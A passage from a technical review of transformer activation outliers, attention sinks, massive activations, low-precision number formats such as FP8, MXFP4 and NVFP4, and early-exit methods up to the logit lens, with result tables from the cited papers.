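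| BERT, 109M | gated | 39.2 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| OPT, 125M | ordinary | 340 | 15.84 | 21.18 |
| OPT, 125M | clipped softmax | 63.2 | 16.29 | 37.20 |
| OPT, 125M | gated | 8.7 | 15.55 | 16.02 |
| OPT, 1.3B | ordinary | 428 | 12.13 | 990 |
| OPT, 1.3B | gated | 67.2 | 12.21 | 29.95 |

The BERT results fit the explanation well. In a further test, a softmax that could produce exact ones but not exact zeros left the 8-bit perplexity at 1,469, so the zeros matter rather than the ones. In the image model, gating raised 8-bit accuracy from 69.2% to 79.8%, about one point below the ordinary model's accuracy without rounding.

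Clipped softmax allows exact zeros in OPT as it does in BERT, but it made the 8-bit OPT model worse, and Bondarenko and colleagues say they can't explain why. They also call gating very effective in the larger OPT models. At 1.3 billion parameters, gating reduced the 8-bit perplexity from 990 to 30, but that is still far above the 12.21 the same model had before rounding. Something other than idle heads was probably producing large values too.

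### Attention sinks and massive activations

Research on long texts also found this attention pattern. A program can limit the KV cache by keeping only the keys and values of recent tokens, but the model's predictions collapse once the program drops the first few tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) attributes the collapse to these tokens being attention sinks, which receive a great deal of attention whatever they contain. The paper's method, StreamingLLM, also keeps the first tokens' keys and values, which let existing models process texts of up to 4 million tokens without fine-tuning. This reduced the computing resources needed for inference without changing outliers or number formats.

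Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, connected the sinks to extreme values in the hidden states. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622, while the median magnitude was 0.2. Sun and colleagues call a value a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In a short text, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a layer of LLaMA2-7B's hidden states are massive activations. These are all in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30.

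Sun and colleagues also looked for outlier dimensions, using Dettmers's criteria. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations. This is partly because the criteria require large values at 6% or more of token positions. The difference still matters for quantization, because when each token has its own scale, a massive activation reduces precision only for the one or two tokens that contain it, while an outlier dimension reduces it for nearly all tokens.

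Sun and colleagues tested what massive activations do by changing them in the layer where they first appear, then running the rest of the model.

| LLaMA2-7B | WikiText perplexity | Average accuracy, five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no harm. The model evidently depends on the large values, but they act as constants and carry almost no information about the text, since replacing them with their average over 100 other texts works equally well. Not every model depends on them, however. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which suppressing massive activations did no harm in some architectures.

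In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations from layer 3 onwards, right after these activations appear. Sun and colleagues then trained models whose attention had an extra learned key and value that did not depend on the text, and these models developed no massive activations. This is good evidence that ordinary models use massive activations to give attention a fixed target, and it agrees with the do-nothing account.

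Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how one large value can have this effect. The crucial step is normalization, which in Llama divides a hidden state by the root mean square of its values. If a token has massive activations of 2,600 and −1,500, and its other 4,094 values are about 0.2, normalization changes the large values to about 55 and −32 and the others to about 0.004. The next layer therefore receives nearly the same vector for any token with these massive activations, and its attention heads can learn to turn that vector into a key that attracts attention.

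The large values come from one or two early feed-forward networks. In Llama, these networks compute two transformed versions of their input and multiply them entry by entry. If a token's hidden state points in one specific direction, both versions are large in the same entries, so the product grows with the square of the input. Unusually large weights in the network's last matrix then amplify the product. Near the end of the model, another layer cancels the large values by adding almost the same values with the opposite sign. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) narrowed the trigger to a single dimension of the early network's input. The position of this dimension is fixed for each model.

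Researchers still disagree about whether sinks depend on massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that massive activations, not the softmax, cause sinks, because sinks consistently appear in the layers after massive activations emerge. But two experiments suggest that sinks can form without them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that a different arrangement of normalization suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes another group's method, V-scale, which has the same result and works by weakening the training signal that passes through the value vectors. Massive activations therefore seem to be the usual way sinks form in standard models, but not the only way.

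It is also unclear whether an attention sink means that a head is doing nothing. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found that removing sinks entirely lowered performance, while weakening them improved it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* links sinks to the lengths of text a model sees in training and argues that they push some heads towards nearby tokens. A head that gives 70% of its weight to a sink and 30% to the previous word still adds something, but less than it would without the sink.

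### The optimizer's part in outlier dimensions

None of this explains why some dimensions are consistently large across tokens. The residual stream's additive design gives no coordinate a special role, so QuaRot can rotate the whole stream without changing the model's output. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, interpretability researchers at the AI company Anthropic, investigated the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). They ruled out LayerNorm and limited numerical precision, and attributed the large dimensions to Adam, the optimizer most developers use to train transformers.

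Adam adjusts the step size separately for every parameter, dividing a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Suppose the gradient is consistently 10 for one parameter and 0.1 for another. Plain gradient descent changes the first parameter a hundred times as much, while Adam changes both by about the same amount. Unlike plain gradient descent's path, Adam's therefore depends on which coordinates the parameters are written in. This shows how training can single out individual coordinates, though not why only a few become so large.

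Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested the idea by training small GPT-2 models with different optimizers. They measured outliers by kurtosis, which is about 3 for values that follow a bell curve and approaches the number of dimensions when one value is far larger than the rest. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, both of which scale each parameter's steps separately, but between 3 and 5 with plain gradient descent. But plain gradient descent is too slow for practical use, and the models trained with it ran for eight times as many steps.

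They therefore designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's scaling, and rotates the resulting step back. The architecture stays the same, so this adds nothing to the cost of inference. For the sinks they used another remedy, softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator:

$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

The weights now add up to less than one, and a head can have no effect by making all its scores very negative. The table shows both changes in a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. The second column gives the share of cases across all heads and tokens in which the first token received the most attention.

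| Training | First token gets most attention | Largest value, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.7% | 7,018 | 141.5 | 22.9 |
| Softmax-1 | 2.4% | 1,134 | 144.2 | 22.7 |
| OrthoAdam | 42.4% | 4,285 | 20.2 | 23.1 |
| Both | 1.9% | 318 | 7.3 | 22.8 |

Softmax-1 nearly eliminated the sink and cut the largest value at the first token by a factor of six, but it did not reduce the outliers at other tokens. OrthoAdam had roughly the opposite effect. This is the clearest evidence that massive activations and outlier dimensions have different causes, even though in GPT-2 the same dimensions are often large at every token and largest at the first. The models without sinks predicted text as well as the ordinary model, so a model trained this way from the start doesn't need sinks.

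Kaul and colleagues conclude that the two phenomena are unrelated and that adaptive optimizers such as Adam are the primary cause of the outliers. In their Llama-style model of the same size, however, OrthoAdam alone left the kurtosis at 169.5, compared with 170 for ordinary training. Only combining it with softmax-1 lowered the kurtosis, to 6.9. Normalization also matters. All the models in the table use normalization with one learned scale for the whole vector. With the usual version, which learns a scale for each dimension, a GPT-2 trained with OrthoAdam and softmax-1 had a kurtosis of 381, higher than the 230 with Adam.

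Outliers can form without normalization's scaling factors, although that result seems to support the old suspicion that these factors cause them. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, had removed the factors, and normalization with no learned parameters gave the highest kurtosis of the versions they compared. Outliers shrank greatly only when they removed the normalization layers themselves. To keep training stable, they scaled down what each layer adds to the residual stream and normalized the queries and keys inside attention. This design matched the perplexity of the standard one at 1.2 billion parameters.

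He and colleagues also found that Adam is partly responsible for outliers. Lower learning rates reduced them, and so did SOAP, an existing optimizer that runs Adam in rotated coordinates derived from the gradients rather than chosen at random. SOAP worked even with ordinary normalization. Outliers were worst in layers where the hidden states of different tokens had become very similar. The researchers give a mathematical argument for a link, but concede that it isn't fully rigorous.

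The do-nothing account still explains attention sinks well, along with much of the size of massive activations. It doesn't explain outlier dimensions, which depend on how the optimizer and normalization interact. Kaul and colleagues regard these dimensions as an artefact of the optimizer that corresponds to nothing meaningful in the text. That is probably too strong a claim for models that have already formed them, because zeroing the dimensions damages those models. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds* cites a 2025 finding by Macocco and colleagues that outlier dimensions in the last layer raise the scores of frequent tokens, which agrees with the correlation Puccetti found in BERT.

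### What changed training does for low precision

The next table shows how quantization affects several of these models. Each perplexity cell gives the value before and after quantization. The exception is the changed model in the last row, whose first figure already includes 4-bit activations, so the second adds only the quantization of the weights. In the SOAP row, both models were trained without dropout and at the same high learning rate.

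| Change | Model | Outliers, ordinary and changed | Bits | Ordinary model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-1 and OrthoAdam | GPT-2, 1.4B | largest value 56,798 and 182 | W8A8 | 13.44 → 45.05 | 13.33 → 13.45 |
| Softmax-1 and OrthoAdam | GPT-2, 1.4B | as above | 4-bit weights | 13.44 → 3,578 | 13.33 → 13.6 |
| No normalization layers, SOAP | OPT, 125M | kurtosis 61.4 and 1.2 | W8A8 | 15.40 → 59.0 | 14.71 → 14.87 |
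| Activation regularization | 1B | – | W4A4 | 23.57 → 113,233 | 24.10 → 24.57 |

(He and colleagues calculate kurtosis from each dimension's typical size, so their figures are not comparable with Kaul's.)

The changed models lose very little when quantized, but the ordinary models are a weak baseline because they were quantized by plain rounding with coarse scales. Kaul and colleagues report a perplexity of 191,478 for Llama-2-7B under their 4-bit scheme, which uses one scale per weight channel. In the AWQ experiments, the same model lost little from plain 4-bit rounding when each scale covered only 128 weights. Someone who only wants 4-bit weights can therefore get most of the benefit without retraining. Changed training is easier to justify when the activations must also be in low precision.

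The last row of the table comes from *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* by Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024). Their stated aim was 4-bit arithmetic. They followed a one-billion-parameter model through training and found that outlier dimensions emerge early, mostly in layers that read from the residual stream. In the outlier dimensions they examined closely, the values averaged far from zero but were no more spread out than in other dimensions. Nrusimha and colleagues then simulated 4-bit rounding of each layer's input during training and let the model learn where to cut off large values.

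Simulated rounding alone moved part of the problem into the weights, which became harder to round, so the researchers added a penalty on the kurtosis of each layer's output. The model's perplexity at W4A4 was 24.57 with both measures, 25.32 with simulated rounding alone, and 8,720 with the penalty alone. The method slowed training by about 10%, and it has to start early. When the researchers applied simulated rounding to a finished model with 300 million parameters, perplexity at W4A4 stayed 16% above the original.

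Nrusimha and colleagues needed to know where and when outliers form, but not why. Their method penalizes large values directly, and they arrived at it partly by trial, after more obvious penalties on the weights made training unstable. Clipped softmax, gated attention and softmax-1 instead follow from the do-nothing account, and OrthoAdam from the hypothesis about Adam. Bondarenko and colleagues wanted easier quantization from the outset, whereas Kaul and He give both understanding and quantization as motives. SOAP already existed as a way to train in fewer steps when He and colleagues discovered that it also reduces outliers.

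*Differential Transformer* (2024) had a different purpose, which was to stop models from paying attention to irrelevant text. In this architecture, each head computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other:

$$\left(\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^\top}{\sqrt d}\right) - \lambda\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)\right)V.$$

The factor $\lambda$ is learned. Weight that both sets place on the same token largely cancels, so a head can get close to zero without an extreme score. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the largest attention score before the softmax fell from 318 to 38.8. When the researchers rounded only these scores, the new design at 4 bits was about as accurate on one task as an ordinary transformer at 6 bits. The largest value in the hidden states fell by only about half, from 3,609 to 1,688. That is about 1,400 times the median,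 so it is still a massive activation by Sun's definition. The researchers didn't quantize the hidden states, so it is uncertain how much the design would help with the matrix multiplications that take up most of the computation.

*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training*, a 2025 method aimed at 4-bit quantization, builds on the optimizer explanation for outliers. For most of the model, it replaces Adam with Muon, which doesn't scale each parameter's steps separately. It also uses a normalization with a single scale. The attention changes now appear in widely used models too. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has gates on its attention output, much like those of Bondarenko and colleagues. OpenAI's gpt-oss models add a term to the softmax's denominator, as softmax-1 does, but each head learns its own value instead of using 1. OpenAI also released these models with most of their weights in a 4-bit format with small blocks,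 so their low memory use is little evidence of what the extra term contributes.

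## 2022 to 2026: number formats that confine outliers to small blocks

The 4-bit format of the gpt-oss models belongs to a family that chip makers and AI companies have developed since 2022. These formats use floating-point numbers, which have finer steps near zero, and give each small block of values its own scale, so a large value coarsens the steps only within its block. They don't remove outliers, and software can use them without knowing which dimensions the outliers are in.

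### Eight bits with uneven steps

An 8-bit integer format spaces its values evenly. A floating-point format stores a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, much like scientific notation with powers of two, so the distance between neighbouring values grows with their size. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) proposed two 8-bit floating-point formats on behalf of NVIDIA, Arm and Intel. E4M3 has four exponent bits, three mantissa bits and a largest value of 448. E5M2 moves one bit from the mantissa to the exponent, which raises the largest value to 57,344 but makes the steps coarser. The paper recommended E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients.

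Dettmers's row of ten values shows why this helps. With 8-bit integers, the −67 required steps of 0.53, and the mean error was 0.12. If the software scales the row so that −67 becomes −448 in E4M3, the mean error falls to about 0.005. For example, −0.10 comes back as −0.103, −0.38 as −0.374 and 0.34 as 0.336. E4M3 has eight steps between one power of two and the next, so rounding changes a number by at most about 6%, however large the outlier beside it, unless the number is extremely small.

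Micikevicius and colleagues converted trained 16-bit models to both number formats, with one scale per activation tensor. BERT's scores are for question answering, where higher is better. The GPT-3 figures are perplexities.

| Model | 16 bits | 8-bit integers | E4M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 88.19 | 76.89 | 88.09 |
| BERT-large | 90.87 | 89.65 | 90.94 |
| GPT-3, 126M | 19.01 | 28.37 | 19.43 |
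| GPT-3, 1.3B | 10.19 | 12.74 | 10.29 |
| GPT-3, 6.7B | 8.51 | 10.29 | 8.41 |

*FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) concludes that FP8 is less accurate than 8-bit integers for most well-behaved layers but can be more accurate for layers with significant outliers. It also estimates that FP8 multiplication circuits are 50% to 180% less efficient than 8-bit integer ones. For the few problematic transformer layers, it recommends keeping activations in 16 bits or retraining the model with simulated rounding.

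### One scale for every 128 numbers

The Chinese company DeepSeek combined FP8 with much smaller groups. Its model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and the company used E4M3 for most of the matrix multiplications in training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each scale covers 128 channels of one token's activations, or a square of 128 by 128 weights. Among earlier FP8 training schemes, the finest that *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) found had one scale per row.

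The matrix units of DeepSeek's H800 GPUs could not apply scales that change along the hidden dimension. DeepSeek's engineers therefore had the matrix units add up 128 products at a time, then moved each partial sum to the GPU's general-purpose units, which applied the scales and kept the running total in 32 bits. This also fixed a precision problem, since the matrix units kept only about 14 bits while adding. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products, the resulting error reached nearly 2%. Moving the partial sums takes time, so the engineers asked chip makers for matrix units that accept the scales directly.

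They tested the scheme on two smaller models, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. In both, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers, although the engineers kept several sensitive parts, including normalization and attention, in higher precision. These training results also matter for inference because, as Micikevicius and colleagues point out, a model trained in FP8 can run in FP8 without conversion.

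The shape of the groups matters as well as their size. When DeepSeek grouped the activation gradients into 128-by-128 squares, training of a 16-billion-parameter model diverged. Its engineers suspect this happened because some tokens have far larger gradients than others, and a square covering 128 tokens can't isolate them.

### Blocks of 32 and blocks of 16

A year before DeepSeek-V3, seven companies, including Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD and Meta, had agreed on a standard with even smaller groups. Darvish Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, define blocks of 32 numbers that share one 8-bit scale. The scale has only exponent bits, so it is always a power of two. MXFP8 stores the numbers in E4M3 or E5M2. MXFP4 stores each number with one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, so the only possible values before scaling are 0, 0.5,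 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives.

NVIDIA's format, NVFP4, uses the same 4-bit numbers in blocks of 16. Its block scales are E4M3 numbers, which can take values between powers of two, and another scale applies to the whole tensor. *MXCode* (2026) gives the storage requirements of the two 4-bit formats, and the table lists them alongside the 8-bit schemes.

| Format | Exponent and mantissa bits | Numbers per scale | Type of scale | Bits per number |
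|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, activations | 4 and 3 | 128 | 32-bit floating point | 8.25 |
| MXFP8 | 4 and 3, or 5 and 2 | 32 | power of two | 8.25 |
| MXFP4 | 2 and 1 | 32 | power of two | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 2 and 1 | 16 | E4M3 | 4.5 |

To multiply two blocks with scales $X^A$ and $X^B$, the chip computes

$$X^A X^B \sum_{i=1}^{32} P^A_i\,P^B_i,$$

where the $P_i$ are the stored low-precision numbers. Applying power-of-two scales takes no multiplication, only an addition of exponents, as *Cruella* (2026) explains. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs support both MXFP4 and NVFP4 in their matrix units, according to *M2XFP* (2026), and *CertiSum* (2026) reports that AMD's MI350X supports MXFP4.

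Small blocks keep most values in a hidden state from sharing a scale with an outlier. The 6.7-billion-parameter model that Dettmers and colleagues examined had outliers in 6 of its 4,096 dimensions. A hidden state of that width fills 128 blocks of 32, and at most 6 of those blocks, or 4.7%, contain an outlier. With blocks of 16, at most 6 of 256 do, or 2.3%. With DeepSeek's groups of 128, up to 6 of 32 do, or 19%, and with one scale per token, every value shares its scale with the outliers. These figures would be the same if the six outliers were in different dimensions for every token, so a block format only requires each token to have few outliers, whereas LLM.int8() requires them to line up in columns.

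4-bit rounding severely damages a block that contains an outlier. Suppose a block contains one outlier of 60 and ordinary values with a standard deviation of 1. In MXFP4, the specification's basic rule takes the largest power of two that doesn't exceed the block's maximum, here 32, and divides it by 4, which gives a scale of 8. Every value with a magnitude below 2 then rounds to zero, including about 95% of the ordinary values. Dividing the outlier by the scale gives 7.5, which is above the format's maximum of 6, so the software reduces it to 6, and multiplying by the scale again gives 48. NVFP4 can use a scale of 10, which recovers the 60, but almost all of the ordinary values still become zero. Six outliers in separate blocks put 186 ordinary values at risk in MXFP4 and 90 in NVFP4.

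The type of scale matters much less at 8 bits than at 4. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) points out that the largest 4-bit value is only 12 times the smallest one above zero. For the 8-bit format E4M3, the ratio is about 229,000. Rounding the scale to a power of two can waste up to a factor of two of a format's range, which is a small loss for E4M3 but a significant one at 4 bits. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) gives this as one reason for NVFP4's smaller blocks and finer scales.

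### How much accuracy survives

Darvish Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*, tested the standard by converting finished models directly, with no sample text and no retraining. The table gives their results for LLaMA-7B. MXINT8 stores 8-bit integers in blocks of 32, and LAMBADA asks a model for the last word of a long passage. (The perplexities are not comparable with those in earlier tables, because the test set-up differs.)

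| Weights | Activations | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 9.49 | 73.6% |
| MXINT8 | MXINT8 | 9.50 | 73.1% |
| MXFP8 | MXFP8 | 9.77 | 72.0% |
| MXFP6 | MXFP6 | 9.63 | 72.4% |
| MXFP4 | MXFP8 | 11.48 | 67.5% |
| MXFP4 | MXFP6 | 11.15 | 67.8% |
| MXFP4 | MXFP4 | 27.20 | 55.7% |

At 8 bits, integers were more accurate than floating-point numbers. When each scale covers only 32 values, few blocks contain an outlier, and evenly spaced steps suit the other blocks better. Small blocks made a large difference for BERT-base. It lost 11.3 points in Micikevicius's test, which used 8-bit integers and one scale per activation tensor, but only 0.05 in another group's test of MXINT8. The two groups' baselines differed slightly, but not enough to explain the gap.

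At 4 bits, blocks of 32 are not enough by themselves to preserve a model's quality. Perplexity nearly triples when both weights and activations are in MXFP4. Most of the increase comes from the activations, since 4-bit weights with 6-bit activations raise perplexity by only 1.66. The LAMBADA accuracy of the larger GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, also fell, from 75.5% at 32 bits to 62.3% with MXFP4 for both, but it was 75.4% with MXFP4 weights and MXFP6 activations.

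OpenAI used MXFP4 for weights to reduce memory use, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Both models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks. These expert networks hold over 90% of the parameters, and OpenAI quantized their weights, including the quantization in the last phase of training so the models could adapt to it. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and takes up about 65 GB, compared with about 234 GB for 16-bit weights. It fits on a single 80 GB GPU, and the smaller one runs on machines with 16 GB of memory.

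Speed is harder to determine than accuracy. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues emulated the formats in software on GPUs that didn't support them, so their experiments measured only accuracy. Compared with 16-bit weights, MXFP4 reduces the bytes a chip must fetch by a factor of 3.8 and NVFP4 by 3.6, so the smaller weights can speed up memory-bound decoding by at most about those factors.

### What the designers gave as their reasons

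The standard's designers based their argument on dynamic range, the ratio between the largest and smallest values a format can hold. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues write that one scale per tensor isn't enough below 8 bits because those formats have too little range. As evidence they cite four papers on block scaling, the earliest from 2018, two years before Luo and colleagues described BERT's outliers. The specification traces its ideas to Microsoft's earlier block formats. Neither their paper nor the specification cites a study of outlier dimensions, though LLM.int8() had been public for a year.

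Micikevicius and colleagues also base their case on dynamic range and the resources arithmetic requires. They build on FP8 training research from 2018 and 2019. One of the 2019 papers had already suggested shifting E4M3's range to accommodate activation outliers, according to *Efficient Post-training Quantization with FP8 Formats* (2023). Format designers therefore knew that large activation values could cause trouble before anyone had traced them to fixed dimensions of a language model.

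DeepSeek's report names outliers as a frequent obstacle to low-precision training. It cites two attempts to explain where large values come from, Sun's paper on massive activations and He's on outlier features, and lists LLM.int8() among the work that inspired its framework. But DeepSeek's scaling scheme uses none of the detail in those papers, such as which dimensions or tokens are affected. DeepSeek describes the scheme as highly consistent with the microscaling idea.

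Micikevicius and Darvish Rouhani, who worked on the older formats, also contributed to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025).

### Rotating within and across blocks

Because MXFP4 loses so much accuracy when it holds activations, researchers tried adding the rotations from QuaRot and SpinQuant. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) compared several rotations by average score on five tasks. With plain rounding, the rotations improved MXFP4 slightly but made NVFP4 slightly worse. The size of the rotated groups, 16 or 256 dimensions, made little difference.

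*FLAMIA* (2026) found the same pattern inside attention, with larger effects. When the keys had outlier channels, rotating queries and keys raised the cosine similarity between the 4-bit and exact outputs from 0.749 to 0.816 in MXFP4, but lowered it from 0.937 to 0.857 in NVFP4. The paper's explanation is that NVFP4's small blocks already isolate the outlier, and rotation spreads it into every block. In training runs, however, turning rotation on or off made no difference beyond the usual variation between runs.

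The earlier example, with 4,096 dimensions, six outliers of 60 and a standard deviation of 1 elsewhere, shows the trade-off. Rotating the whole hidden state gives every entry a standard deviation of about 2.5, so all blocks need steps about 2.5 times as coarse as an outlier-free block needed before. In return, the outliers' neighbours no longer round to zero. NVFP4 gains little from the rotation because it lost at most 90 neighbours and already represented the outliers well. MXFP4 has more to gain because it lost up to 186 neighbours and represented each 60 as 48. The error on one such outlier adds more than four times as much squared error as losing all 31 of its neighbours.

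Rotating smaller groups takes less computation and keeps an outlier from spreading to every block. *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) proves that larger groups usually leave a smaller maximum after rotation, though in the worst case, making a group $k$ times as large raises the maximum by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$.

Training recipes reflect the difference between the formats. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes an NVFP4 recipe that rotates only in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. In the forward pass, the format's two levels of scales handle the activations' range, so the finished model needs no rotation at inference. The recipe keeps the last four layers in 16 bits because the largest activation spikes consistently occur there. Quartet, a method for MXFP4, rotates in both passes. *Training an MoE LLM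 in MXFP4* (2026) also uses random Hadamard rotations to train gpt-oss-20b. The model reached a loss of 3.3350, against 3.3283 with 16-bit numbers, which corresponds to a perplexity about 0.7% higher. The researchers closed about half of the gap that remained after rotation and the other standard measures by stopping weights from flipping back and forth between neighbouring 4-bit values, a problem separate from activation outliers.

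Other recent methods deal with the outliers that remain inside the blocks. *OCGQuant* (2026) chooses which channels share an NVFP4 block, much as Bondarenko and colleagues sorted BERT's dimensions into groups in 2021. In Llama-3.1-8B, it had the lowest rounding error of the methods compared, measured at the output of the last feed-forward matrix in each layer. The paper also describes ARCQuant, which adds extra channels to compensate for the outliers. Both methods depend on identifying the channels with large values, so the location of the outliers is useful again at 4 bits.

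## 2016 to 2023: early exit before and after the logit lens

Low-precision numbers reduce the compute each layer needs, and early exit reduces the number of layers that run. It works one token at a time, taking the output from an intermediate layer and skipping the rest. Engineers had been building networks with early exits for four years when the logit lens appeared in August 2020 and made it well known that intermediate layers often already hold the final prediction. Early exit follows directly from that observation, but the idea did not come from interpretability.

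### Exits and dropped layers in image networks

Surat Teerapittayanon, Bradley McDanel and H. T. Kung published *BranchyNet: Fast Inference via Early Exiting from Deep Neural Networks* in 2016. BranchyNet adds output classifiers between the layers of a network, so the network can classify an easy image without running the remaining layers.

In the same year, Gao Huang and colleagues introduced stochastic depth, which randomly drops layers of an image network during training. LayerDrop, which Angela Fan, Edouard Grave and Armand Joulin published in September 2019, does the same in transformers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes both as regularization, a way to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. The title of the LayerDrop paper, *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*,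 suggests that saving computation was also an aim, since a model trained to work with layers missing can run with fewer of them.

Andreas Veit and colleagues found in 2016 that image networks with residual connections still worked well after the researchers deleted a layer, even without such training, unlike networks without these connections. Transformers also use this additive design.

### A translation model with six exits

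Grave also helped bring early exit to text generation. *Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (Elbayad, Gu and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Facebook AI Research, is motivated by the waste of using a system with two billion parameters to translate a phrase like "Thank you". It cites BranchyNet and other image networks, as well as a 2016 method by Alex Graves that lets recurrent networks, an older design, determine how long to compute. It does not cite Veit's experiments or any study of what a transformer's hidden states contain.

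Their model has two halves. An encoder reads the source sentence, and a decoder with six layers writes the translation one token at a time. Elbayad and colleagues attached an output classifier to every decoder layer $n$, which computes

$$p(y_{t+1}\mid h_t^n) = \text{softmax}(W_n h_t^n)$$

from the hidden state $h_t^n$ of token $t$. Training minimizes the average loss over all six classifiers, so every layer learns to produce a usable prediction. On the larger of their two datasets, this lengthened training by only about 1%.

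Early exit causes a problem in generation that it doesn't cause in image recognition. If one token exits after layer 2 and the next continues to layer 5, attention at layer 5 needs keys and values that the model never computed for the earlier token. Elbayad and colleagues copy the last hidden state upwards and compute the missing keys and values from the copy. Training the model on random mixtures of exits, which they expected to help it handle copied states, worked slightly worse than ordinary training, even when tokens exited at random layers. They suspect that residual connections already carry features from lower layers upwards, so that a copied state resembles what the upper layers normally receive.

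The model also needs a rule for when to stop, and they compared several.

- **One decision in advance.** A small classifier picks the exit layer, either for the whole sentence from the encoder's output or for each token after the first decoder layer.
- **A decision after every layer.** A small classifier estimates the probability that the token can leave now, and the token leaves once this exceeds a threshold.
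- **The model's own confidence.** The token leaves once the highest next-token probability exceeds a threshold. This needs no extra training.

To train the small classifiers, Elbayad and colleagues had to label each token with a suitable exit. In one version the label is

$$\arg\max_n\,(C_t^n - \lambda n),$$

where $C_t^n$ is 1 if layer $n$ ranks the correct token first and 0 otherwise. With a penalty $\lambda$ of 0.1 per layer, this selects the first layer that gets the token right. If no layer does, it selects layer 1, because more computation wouldn't help.

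The next table compares the German-to-English translations of six ordinary models of different depths with those of one model that always exits at the same layer. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, out of 100.

| Decoder layers used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate models | 34.2 | 35.3 | 35.6 | 35.7 | 35.6 | 35.9 |
| One model with six exits | 34.1 | 35.5 | 35.8 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 36.2 |

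When the model decided after every layer whether to stop, it scored 34.73 on the test set, about the same as an ordinary six-layer model, while using 1.42 decoder layers per token on average, 76% fewer. But the table shows that a separate model with a single decoder layer loses only 1.7 points, so this task needs few decoder layers. On English-to-French, with 35.5 million training sentences instead of 160,000, the model needed 2.40 layers to match the ordinary one, 60% fewer.

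Stopping on confidence worked nearly as well when measured in layers, but it uses far more arithmetic. Measuring confidence requires scoring all 44,000 tokens in the vocabulary after each layer, which by the paper's formulas takes roughly three times as many operations as running another decoder layer. The small stopping classifier avoids this. Elbayad and colleagues counted layers and operations but didn't time their models, so the paper doesn't establish how much faster translation became.

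Tokens at the start of a sentence tended to use more layers than tokens at the end. The full stop and the end-of-sentence marker needed the least computation.

### Exits for BERT

In the first half of 2020, several groups added early exits to BERT. DeeBERT and FastBERT both appeared in April. Early exit is easier in BERT than in translation because BERT gives one answer for a whole passage and all tokens move through the layers together, so no later token needs the skipped hidden states.

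Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) report in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* that most early-exit methods for BERT-like models use some measure of the model's own confidence to decide when to stop, while others train a small classifier or choose the exit in advance. Elbayad and colleagues had compared the same options. According to Belrose and colleagues, DeeBERT is based on the observation that easy examples take less computation to classify than difficult ones.

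### The logit lens

All these models could predict from their intermediate layers because engineers had trained classifiers there. The logit lens showed that a model without such training can do something similar. The blogger nostalgebraist described it in August 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

In Belrose's notation, a transformer's scores for the next token are

$$\text{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\text{later layers}} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big]W_U,$$

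where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $F_{\ell'}$ is the contribution of a later layer $\ell'$, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens leaves out the sum:

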